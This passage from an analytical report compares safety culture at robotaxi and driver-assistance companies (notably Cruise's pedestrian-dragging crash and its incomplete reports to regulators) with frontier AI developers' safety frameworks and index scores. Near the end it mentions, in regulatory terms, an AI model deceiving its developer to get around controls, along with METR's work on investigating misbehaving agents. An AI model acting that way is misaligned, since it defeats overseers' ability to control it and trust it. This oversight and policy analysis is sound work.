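The car sped up while she was in its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not treat this as a danger. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. By the time she landed, the software was tracking her only intermittently, and it eventually braked for an unidentified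 object.

The software then classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling over a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. Remote staff had no time to intervene. The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not triggered an early stop.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault, so the hazard was a limit of the design, the kind that ISO 21448 covers. Koopman thinks that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed them too early for business and publicity reasons. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests a cheaper precaution: after any crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote worker's approval before moving. Cruise had some reason to want its cars out of the way quickly, because the city had repeatedly complained that they blocked traffic.

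### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise (2024) later published Quinn Emanuel's findings in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid rides. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that day. The authorities nevertheless received quite different accounts:

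| Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire departments | Showed the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging |
| NHTSA | Had trouble playing the video on 3 October but sent a copy that day; left the dragging out of written reports on 3 and 11 October |
| California DMV | Had trouble playing the video on 3 October and did not mention the dragging; sent a copy ten days later |
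| CPUC | Did not mention the dragging by phone on 3 October; gave a full account on 19 October, according to the CPUC |
| Journalists | Showed a clip without the dragging |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. When the picture froze or went blank, they did not describe what the officials had missed. Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet. Co-founder and chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding it.

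The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and filed a recall of 950 driving systems on 2 November. It decided on the recall within 31 days of the crash, faster than in six of the nine recalls by Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. So a company can recall quickly and still withhold the most important fact about a crash, although Cruise had little to lose from a recall once its cars were off the road.

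Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for the two incomplete reports, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Two months later, it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

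The admission is stronger evidence than the lawyers' finding because Cruise made it against its own interest. But companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video before it filed the first incomplete report, which makes it less likely that it meant to hide the dragging. At the very least, Cruise's managers waited for officials to discover bad news that the company should have volunteered.

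### How much of the blame belongs to GM?

GM owned about 80 per cent of Cruise, GM executives held four of the seven board seats, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired the board. GM's head of product safety met regularly with Cruise's leaders. But Mathews (2024) reports that GM left them to run daily operations and deal with regulators (*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*). Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise largely operated independently.

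Cruise's behaviour seems to have changed as it grew. Dan Ammann, a GM veteran, ran the company from 2019 until Vogt replaced him at the end of 2021. One former employee told Mathews that the cars were "thoroughly tested" before paid service began in 2022, and that Cruise would shrink or stop the fleet over small problems at the time. Others thought the cars were not ready. By 2023, according to someone who worked there, Cruise had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue, and Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

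Critics of software companies can reasonably treat the Cruise case as evidence against new entrants. Vogt and his colleagues made the worst decisions, and Barra agreed with an analyst who called the handling of the crisis "un-GM-like". In George Mason University's *NPR* item, Cummings compares Cruise to a "bull in a china shop" and recalls that everyone in her circle expected it to have the worst accident.

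It is just as reasonable to count the Cruise case against GM as an owner. Cruise had no chief safety officer, and GM had enough board seats to insist on one. GM also knew from its ignition switch defect how much damage a company can do by failing to pass on bad news. In The Autopian's *How Much Safer Do We Need Cars To Be Than Drivers* (2024), the robotics engineer Adam Cook blames both Vogt's "incompetence" in building a safety culture and GM's "negligence on oversight". The article also reports a theory from John Krafcik, a former head of Hyundai's American business and of Cruise's main rival, Waymo. He thinks Cruise set its safety targets too low in a race to market and could not afford to raise them later, which could happen at a company of any origin.

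The case best supports the claim that a carmaker's ownership is not enough to pass on its habits. It is much weaker evidence of how GM handles risk in products that its own engineers develop, such as Super Cruise.

After the crash, GM took direct control of Cruise, replaced most of its managers and cut its annual budget by $1 billion. It also hired Steve Kenner, formerly Ford's global director of automotive safety, who could veto every step of the return to the road. But in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed its driverless service, GM stopped funding the taxis and moved the work to driver assistance and personal vehicles. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. These reasons are commercial, so they don't show that a carmaker's caution led to the closure. It is also unknown whether Kenner would have kept his veto under renewed pressure to grow.

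### The rival explanations

#### Level 2 or Level 4

The level of automation explains the kind of failure fairly well. Ford and Tesla have different backgrounds, but both had crashes when private drivers stopped paying attention. Cruise's car had no driver to notice that a woman was trapped under it. The level of automation does not explain how well a company handles its main hazard, since Cruise and Waymo both ran Level 4 taxis in San Francisco and had very different crash records.

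#### Test programme or commercial product

The stage of the product might explain ATG's weak controls, since ATG was testing an unfinished system when one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but Cruise's controls also failed when it was already charging for rides. Test programmes also differ. Before its fatal crash, ATG repeatedly caught operators using their phones but did not tighten supervision. When motorcyclists ran into Zoox's test cars as the cars braked, Zoox took interim measures within a day, though this was six years later, when ATG's crash was well known in the field.

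Commercial service adds pressure to keep cars on the road, because a company loses income whenever it withdraws them. Cruise and Waymo both faced this pressure when deciding whether to pause service, Cruise after the dragging and Waymo after its cars passed school buses. Both chose to continue, although Waymo has paused on other occasions.

#### Who pays for failure

A robotaxi operator cannot blame a crash on a customer's driving, whereas the seller of a Level 2 car can. This was not enough to make Uber's ATG or GM's Cruise careful, possibly because their parent companies absorbed most of the losses.

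Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was worth $8 million to $12 million, Mathews reports. Cruise also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and the CPUC fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Losing the permit did far more damage than the settlement and penalties, which together came to at most about $14 million, or 0.14 per cent of the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise.

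Cruise's employees also had a financial stake in the company, which paid them partly in shares. In early 2024, GM offered to buy those shares for $11 to $12 each, down from about $25 at the end of 2023, and then switched employees' pay entirely to cash. It is hard to tell whether being paid partly in shares made employees more or less careful, because they stood to gain from growth but also to lose from a disaster.

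#### Permit rules

Arizona let ATG test with almost no requirements, and a stricter state might have asked about operator supervision. But California had licensed both Cruise and Waymo, so its rules cannot explain the difference between them. In August 2023, a week after the CPUC's latest approval, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to scale back, but most of the damage to Cruise's reputation came after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian.

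Permits make a clearer difference to how fast an authority can stop a company. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, whereas NHTSA, which does not license Level 2 systems, investigated Autopilot for 844 days before Tesla decided on a recall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NHTSA because it was examining a complicated pattern of crashes among private drivers, while the DMV was dealing with a single crash and Cruise had left the worst part out of its account.

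#### Competitive pressure

Two people told Mathews that Cruise's staff felt GM was watching them, and one remembered the message as "We have to get on the road. Waymo is better than us." Cruise started commercial service in San Francisco before Waymo did. Waymo had driven 20 million miles with safety drivers before it began fully driverless operation, so a company facing the same competition could choose to move more slowly.

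Competition could also explain the failures at GM and Boeing, but it could explain almost any accident, because nearly every company in this field has rivals and investigators can usually find a manager who was in a hurry. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure the pressure before anything went wrong, using, for example, revenue targets, launch dates and the number of times managers overruled engineers who wanted a delay.

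#### Safety staff from aviation, regulators or carmakers

After their accidents, ATG hired a safety expert from aviation and a former NHTSA official, and Cruise hired Kenner from Ford. A simple tally would therefore link experienced safety staff with companies that had just hurt someone, even if the staff were very good at their jobs.

Cruise's lack of a chief safety officer, which Shladover criticised in Scientific American, is better evidence because it dates from before the crash. But careful managers are more likely to create such a post. A formal system may also do little by itself. GM told investors in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise's Safety Management System would support its expansion, but Shladover concluded that Cruise had no effective safety management system.

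### A fatal crash under a different regulator

The comparisons so far come from the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. A crash in China provides some evidence on whether the same explanations apply elsewhere. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Tongling and caught fire, killing three university students. Xiaomi built its business on phones and other consumer electronics, and the SU7 was its first car, so the company resembles a software-first entrant more than an incumbent.

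The car was using a Level 2 feature for highway driving. Xiaomi's spokesperson says it was travelling at 116 km/h when it reached a construction zone that diverted traffic into the opposite lane (Xu, 2025, *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details*). The system detected an obstacle, issued an alert and began to slow down. The driver took over, but the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

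The length of the warning matters a great deal. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives it as two seconds in one place, but elsewhere reports that the driver took over within a second and crashed three seconds later. At 116 km/h, a car covers about 64 metres in two seconds. Exponent's report on Cruise puts a typical driver's response to an obvious hazard at up to 1.5 seconds, during which this car would travel 48 metres. Hard braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 16 metres would only slow it to about 100 km/h.

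With four seconds' warning, an alert driver might have been able to stop, since the car would have had about 81 metres left after the driver reacted and would have needed 65 to stop. If the warning lasted only two seconds, the design depended on the driver having already seen the barrier. The published timings come from Xiaomi's logs, and the company has an interest in how people interpret them.

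Ford's BlueCruise crashes involved the same basic hazard as Xiaomi's, a stationary obstacle ahead of a fast Level 2 car. Both companies also had emergency braking meant as a backup. Xiaomi's manual warned that its collision warning might miss construction materials, and Ford had similar doubts about its own braking. A century-old American carmaker and a Chinese phone maker with one year of car sales therefore relied on drivers in much the same way to catch obstacles their systems might miss. This supports the view that the product determines the main hazard.

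Competition affected Chinese carmakers of different backgrounds too. KrASIA reports that BYD promoted its driving features aggressively and that Geely and Chery hurried to keep up, which brought highway assistance to cars costing less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Xiaomi's standard SU7 had no lidar, a laser sensor that engineers told KrASIA is better at spotting distant obstacles.

China had started tightening its rules before the crash. In February 2025, two government agencies issued a notice on approving and recalling cars with driver assistance and on updating their software, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. In April, the industry ministry summoned nearly 60 carmaker representatives and gave them instructions on advertising, according to a transcript that Reuters obtained (Insurance Journal, 2025). ETSC's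 *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) lists "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" among the banned terms.

ETSC, a European road safety group, relied on media reports that carmakers would need approval before sending any update to customers' cars. Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* describes a narrower rule that requires companies to report updates in advance but to get approval only for major changes. The ministry said the April meeting merely clarified the February notice. The police warned that a misleading advertisement could bring a fine of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement.

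A rule requiring approval before an update restricts the software industry's habit of releasing early and revising later at any company that has adopted it. If China enforces the rule, carmakers and technology companies there should begin to handle updates more similarly. That convergence would be good evidence that regulation can override a developer's industrial origin, but researchers would need records of rejected or delayed updates to detect it.

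One crash cannot show whether this has happened, and Xiaomi's account reveals little about its managers. Information about Chinese crashes may also be incomplete. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) mentions allegations that the authorities censored reports of deadly autonomous-vehicle crashes. Sidley adds that in April 2026 China still had no mandatory national safety regulation for these vehicles, only proposed standards and a patchwork of local rules.

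### How much nine companies can prove

Adding Tesla and Cruise to the seven undisputed companies still leaves too small a sample for a simple tally. If either Tesla or Cruise counts as an incumbent, but not both, there are four incumbents and five entrants. Suppose an assessor rates four of the nine as good at handling risk. The number of ways to choose those four is

$$\binom{9}{4} = 126$$

Only one of these choices consists of exactly the four incumbents, so if origin had no effect, that result would occur by chance 1 time in 126 (0.8 per cent). It would be impressive, but the assessor could reach it only by rating Tesla or Cruise as good, which would be hard to defend.

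Now swap one company on each side, so that three incumbents and one entrant are good. There are 20 ways to get this result. Adding the perfect one gives the number of results at least as favourable to incumbents:

$$\binom{4}{3}\binom{5}{1} + 1 = 21$$

A result at least this good would occur by chance 21 times in 126, or about 17 per cent of the time, so changing one judgement on each side has turned strong evidence into weak evidence.

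The classification of Tesla and Cruise matters just as much. Consider two possible ratings. An admirer of carmakers might choose Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz and Waymo as the good companies. Someone more troubled by BlueCruise and more impressed by safety cases might replace Ford with Aurora. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to incumbents if origin had no effect:

| Classification of Tesla and Cruise | Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz and Waymo good | GM, Mercedes-Benz, Waymo and Aurora good |
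|---|---|---|
| Both software-first | 6 in 126 (5%) | 51 in 126 (40%) |
| One of each | 21 in 126 (17%) | 81 in 126 (64%) |
| Both incumbents | 45 in 126 (36%) | 105 in 126 (83%) |

With the first rating, classifying both disputed companies as software-first gives a result just under the 5 per cent threshold that researchers often use, while classifying both as incumbents gives 36 per cent. An analyst who chose the labels after seeing the ratings could therefore get either answer, so a fair test would have to fix the labels first.

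A weak result would not show that origin is irrelevant, either. Even if each incumbent had a 75 per cent chance of being good and each entrant a 25 per cent chance, which would be a very large difference, all nine companies would fit the expected pattern only $0.75^9$, or about 7.5 per cent, of the time.

GM owned Cruise and Aurora bought ATG, so there are really fewer than nine separate cases. The rival explanations cause a further problem. If six irrelevant explanations each had a 17 per cent chance of fitting the ratings this well, and the chances were independent, at least one would fit about two times in three:

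$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.67$$

Someone who goes looking for the factor that best sorts nine companies will therefore probably find one, whether or not it matters.

### Which explanations the cases can separate

Matched comparisons are more useful than a tally because they hold some of the factors constant:

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise and Waymo | Level 4 taxis, California permits, software founders | Parent, leaders, pace of launch, safety officer |
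| Ford and Tesla | Level 2, private drivers, NHTSA | Origin (disputed), date of design |
| Ford and Xiaomi | Level 2, stationary obstacle at speed | Origin, country, regulator |
| ATG before and after its crash | Parent, type of product | Safety staff, scrutiny, scale of testing |

Cruise and Waymo had the same kind of product and the same state permits but very different results, so product and permits don't explain the difference between them. The pair is also evidence against explaining results simply by whether a company's founders came from software. Comparing Ford with Xiaomi suggests that a product's main hazard is much the same whatever the developer's origin or country. None of the pairs shows that an established carmaker's habits are worthless, and Ford's stronger driver monitoring may partly result from them.

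The effects of ownership, leadership, competitive pressure and safety staffing are hard to separate in these cases. Cruise's parent was a carmaker, GM, but Cruise also had a founder in charge, ambitious revenue goals and no chief safety officer. GM changed nearly all of these at once after the crash and then closed the service. ATG's reforms coincided with a federal investigation and a much smaller test programme, so nobody can say how much the new safety staff contributed.

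The most useful new case would be a driverless taxi service controlled by a carmaker and running in the same city as Waymo, under the same permits. Motional, which Hyundai controls, could become one, but outsiders would need its driverless mileage and crash data to compare it with Waymo. They would also need to know how much authority Hyundai's safety engineers had over Motional's launches, because a carmaker's ownership share can reveal little about that, as GM's experience with Cruise shows.

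## Frontier AI developers sorted by origin

Applying the contrast between carmakers and software companies to AI would require at least a few developers from a safety-critical engineering industry, such as aviation, nuclear power or car-making, but almost no frontier AI developers have that background.

### Where the developers come from

Google began with web search, Meta with social networking, Microsoft with personal-computer software and Amazon with online shopping. Alibaba in China and Naver in South Korea are also internet companies. OpenAI and Anthropic started as AI research organisations, as did Mistral in France, Z.ai in China, and the smaller North American companies Cohere and Magic. DeepSeek came out of a Chinese hedge fund, and G42 is an AI and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi, but both fit best with the companies founded to work on AI.

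Google DeepMind poses the same problem as Cruise. AI researchers founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sorted by parent company, it goes with the internet companies.

The hardware companies are a little closer to safety-critical engineering. Samsung makes chips and phones and belongs to a group that also builds ships. NVIDIA designs chips and sells computers for automated driving, so some of its engineers have to know ISO 26262.

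The only real candidate for an origin in a safety-critical industry is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX flies astronauts, so xAI now has a parent from a safety-critical engineering industry. SpaceX is also negotiating a merger with the carmaker Tesla and hopes to reach a deal by the end of the year (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). But xAI's staff formed their habits before the SpaceX merger, and Musk led both companies before and after it.

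An observer can learn little from a group of one. Suppose an assessor ranks nine developers and only one has a safety-critical parent. Even if that developer came last, there would be a 1 in 9 (11 per cent) chance of that happening by luck. xAI came seventh in the most recent ranking of nine developers, and a company picked at random would rank seventh or lower one time in three.

Under the classification used for automated driving, nearly all the other developers would count as software-first, so the contrast between carmakers and software companies barely distinguishes them. A narrower comparison is still possible between companies that began on the internet or in software and companies founded to work on AI.

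### How the assessors award their scores

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded their frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. Its 65 criteria are adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governing the whole process.

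On each criterion, a framework scores between 0 per cent, if it does not mention the subject, and 100 per cent, if it deals with it as well as possible. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The best company scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, so even the best company could gain about 20 points by adopting the others' best answers.

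Culture makes up 10 per cent of the governance score and so only 2.5 per cent of the total. It has three equal components: "tone from the top", meaning what the company's leaders commit themselves to; risk culture in daily work, such as training and safety drills; and whether employees can report problems without fear of retaliation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a broader range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The indicators include how models perform on safety benchmarks, how companies respond to serious incidents, and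 how they have treated whistleblowers.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and could weigh the indicators in each domain as they liked. The index converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. For the domain on safety frameworks, the experts used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two assessments partly overlap.

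### Scores by origin

| Developer | Background | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Culture part of that score | Index score, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded for AI | 34% | 63% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Founded for AI | 33% | 20% | 2.28 |
| G42 | Founded for AI | 24% | 47% | |
| xAI | Founded for AI; part of SpaceX since 2026 | 16% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Magic | Founded for AI | 11% | 12% | |
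| Cohere | Founded for AI | 8% | 7% | |
| Z.ai | Founded for AI | | | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Founded for AI | | | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Founded for AI | | | 0.33 |
| Meta | Internet or software | 21% | 3% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | Internet or software | 20% | 12% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Internet or software | 18% | 32% | |
| Amazon | Internet or software | 18% | 17% | |
| Naver | Internet or software | 10% | 8% | |
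| Alibaba Cloud | Internet or software | | | 0.87 |
| NVIDIA | Hardware | 16% | 37% | |

Neither assessment includes Samsung or Baidu. G42's score needs some caution, because SaferAI helped to write its framework.

The next table gives each group's average, with its lowest and highest scores in brackets. It counts xAI among the companies founded for AI.

| | Founded for AI | Internet or software |
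|---|---|---|
| Framework score | 21.0% (8 to 34) | 17.4% (10 to 21) |
| Culture part | 34.5% (7 to 63) | 14.4% (3 to 32) |
| Index score | 1.21 (0.33 to 2.66) | 1.40 (0.87 to 2.01) |

The companies founded for AI average 3.6 points higher than the internet companies on framework scores, but scores within the first group span 26 points. The internet companies average 0.19 higher on the index, but moving Google DeepMind to the other group would reverse the order. Because the index result depends on how one company is classified, it is poor evidence of a difference between the groups.

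Statisticians compare the gap between groups with the spread inside them by working out how much of the total variation the groups account for. If $x_i$ is each company's score, $\bar{x}$ the overall average, $n_g$ the number of companies in group $g$ and $\bar{x}_g$ that group's average, the share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

With NVIDIA as a third group, origin accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in framework scores. Sorting twelve companies into three groups at random would account for 2/11 of the variation on average, or 18 per cent, so origin accounts for less of the variation than a typical random sorting. On the index, origin accounts for about 1 per cent, compared with an average of 12.5 per cent for random sorting into two groups.

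The culture scores are an exception. Origin accounts for 26 per cent of their variation, a little more than the 18 per cent expected by chance, because companies founded for AI write more about culture than internet companies do. However, xAI has the second-highest culture score.

Two other factors, survey response and nationality, separate the index's high and low scorers better than origin does. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of that split would be 1 in 126. But the result is partly circular, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and the answers gave the experts more to reward. Companies with American owners average 1.78 and the others 0.64, but with only nine companies, testing enough factors will turn up one that fits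 by chance.

Origin is easier to see in what the companies write about. Amazon, which runs a large cloud-computing business, scores highest of the twelve on protecting its models from theft (74 per cent) and devotes nearly three pages to matters such as encryption. Microsoft, another cloud company, comes second with 49 per cent. But Google DeepMind scores only 25 per cent, although Google also has a large cloud business. NVIDIA's framework scores highest for risk culture in daily work and defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". This resembles the hazard ratings carmakers use, and NVIDIA may have adopted it from its customers. Even with this way of rating hazards, NVIDIA's overall score is below the median.

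Experience of running a large corporation doesn't seem to help much either. Microsoft and Amazon have long had boards, auditors and formal procedures, yet they score 25 and 21 per cent on governance, behind Anthropic (49) and OpenAI (35). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the older companies may not have applied their experience to AI, or may not have described it in their frameworks. The first explanation would count against the theory that established habits transfer to a new field, while the second would mean the score misses habits the companies do have.

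### Writing about a culture without having one

These scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI graded only the frameworks and accepted every promise in them as stated. The index covers more, but the institute still had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it acknowledges that its approach may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

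The most obvious example is xAI, which earned 58 per cent for culture because, in its framework, it warned of serious risks, promised to protect whistleblowers and said that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A year later, the index's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Uber ATG's ban on phones was also a written policy that did not ensure safe practice.

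The index rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable. But its experts thought Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company, which an assessor who read only the policy would have missed.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In early 2025, xAI's framework used "would" for several commitments, but by August it mostly used "may". Google DeepMind's earlier framework listed three councils that reviewed safety decisions, and the next version replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained this change at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for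 xAI's or Google DeepMind's changes. The companies' practices may not have changed with the wording.

A company can also score worse than it deserves if its private procedures are careful but its published framework is thin, much as a carmaker with an unpublished safety case looks less careful than it is. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, may make this more common. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer.

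If scores are partly accidental, they will vary more within each origin group, and a real difference between the groups will be harder to see. The shares of 6 and 1 per cent are therefore evidence that origin hardly predicts what companies publish, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't affect how they behave.

Newer assessments test the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally doing worst. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Such tests don't rely on documents that may flatter the developer, but they have the same limits as crash rates. A model may behave well because its developer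 is careful, or because the developer trained it for the kind of situation in the test. The open-weight result also reflects a choice of product, since a developer that lets anyone download its model loses control over how people use it, as a carmaker does when it sells a Level 2 car.

### Owners active in both fields

A few owners run both an automated-driving business and an AI developer, so their conduct in one field might predict their conduct in the other. Alphabet owns Waymo and Google DeepMind. Amazon owns Zoox and develops its own AI models. Musk leads Tesla and controls xAI. Baidu runs the Apollo Go taxi service and makes language models.

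| Owner | Driving business | Median days to decide on a recall | AI developer | Framework score | Culture part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Waymo | About 52 | Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Amazon | Zoox | About 65 | Amazon | 18% | 17% |
| Musk | Tesla | 844 (one recall) | xAI | 16% | 58% |
| Baidu | Apollo Go | No comparable filings | Baidu | Not graded | Not graded |

With complete data on all four owners, the test would be fairly demanding. Four owners can be ranked in 24 ways, so if conduct in the two fields were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only 1 time in 24, or about 4 per cent of the time. A single swap of neighbouring owners would make the evidence much weaker. Three rankings differ from a perfect match by one such swap, so chance would produce a result at least that good 4 times in 24, or 17 per cent of the time.

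There is too little data to include Baidu. The other three owners rank in the same order in both fields, with Alphabet first, Amazon second and Musk last. But three owners can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance 1 time in 6.

The agreement is also fragile. Only two points separate each framework score from the next. If Amazon had explained its framework's omitted risks as well as OpenAI did, it would have gained 2.5 points and roughly matched Google DeepMind. In automated driving, Waymo and Zoox are only about two weeks apart, and giving more weight to whether repairs lasted might put Zoox first. Tesla's single recall is hard to compare with the taxi fleets' recalls.

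Ranking the developers by culture score instead of overall score reverses the order, putting Musk's xAI first, Amazon second and Google DeepMind last. The culture score is much more likely to reflect good writing than good safety culture, since otherwise the owner that was slowest to act in automated driving would have the best safety culture in AI. On the index, which does not cover Amazon, Google DeepMind is well ahead of xAI, which is consistent with the driving record.

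The rankings are inconclusive, so the details of each pair are more useful. Musk's companies offer the best support for the view that a shared leader carries habits from one field to another, because in both fields they gave outsiders less information than their peers did. Tesla removes the description of what happened from its federal crash reports, and the chairman of the NTSB said that it had ignored the board's recommendations. xAI released Grok 4 without the promised results and did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, though it had answered the previous one.

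Musk also has the power to impose his habits. He holds 84 per cent of the votes at SpaceX and 20 per cent at Tesla, according to Parekh. If this reading is right, the two companies are alike because of their leader. A shared industrial origin can hardly explain any similarity, since Tesla makes cars, xAI began as an AI research company and SpaceX builds rockets.

These parallels turned up in a deliberate search, though, and almost any two companies would have some. xAI also departs from the pattern in places. Its framework sets out the steps someone could take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI, so that the company can guard against them. Stelling and colleagues call this the best example in the industry, and a habitually secretive company would probably have left it out.

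A comparison of Alphabet's two businesses, Waymo and Google DeepMind, favours the opposite view, that separate units develop their own habits. Waymo's Safety Board can hold back a software release. The index's experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Waymo's clarity about who can stop a release was therefore a poor guide to Google DeepMind's.

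Regulation could account for this without any difference in culture. Waymo has to explain its recall decisions to NHTSA, while no comparable agency makes Google DeepMind publish a chronology when one of its models misbehaves. Both companies have moved from fixed requirements towards case-by-case judgement. Waymo stopped treating a missed target as an automatic reason for delay, and Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of doubling the pace of AI research with the vaguer "substantially accelerating". But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also loosened commitments, so this looks more like a response to competition than something particular to Alphabet.

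Amazon's pair is less informative. Zoox was already an established start-up when Amazon bought it, and Amazon's framework doesn't cover how employees can raise concerns, so it offers little to compare with how Zoox handled its dispute over hard braking.

Baidu would make a better test than Alphabet or Amazon, because it developed both its robotaxis and its language models itself, under the same founder. Outsiders would need to know what Baidu did after its taxis stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, including how soon it told the authorities and whether it kept the cars off the road until it understood the fault. They would also need an equally detailed account of how it responded to a failure in one of its language models.

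## What to compare AI developers on instead

Outsiders could compare the automated driving companies using independent investigations, compulsory defect reports, records of miles driven and some safety arguments that were open to inspection. As of late 2026, AI models have a partial counterpart to each of these, but developers mostly decide how much to provide.

### What evidence exists for AI models

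No agency investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates crashes. The nearest substitutes are non-profit organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, and they can look inside a company only with its permission. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might need. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it depends less on the companies it assesses than Aurora's paid auditor did on Aurora, though it still relies on them for access to their models.

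California and the European Union both require developers to report some incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining them in August 2026. A voluntary EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

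These duties are much narrower than recall law. A carmaker must report a safety defect even if it has hurt nobody, whereas most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition also focuses on harm that has happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report near misses as well. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies' delays.

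Counted exposure is almost entirely missing. Suppose a company's agents carry out $N$ tasks, misbehave seriously in a share $r$ of them, and the company notices a share $c$ of those cases. The number of known cases is then

$$n = N r c$$

Outsiders know $N$ in miles for Waymo's injury crashes, and $c$ is probably close to 1, but for AI agents they usually know only $n$. A company that improved its monitoring from $c = 0.2$ to $c = 0.8$ would report four times as many cases even if its agents behaved as before.

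Developers publish test results and risk reports, but work on AI safety cases shows that these rarely form a complete argument that critics could challenge.

### Five indicators

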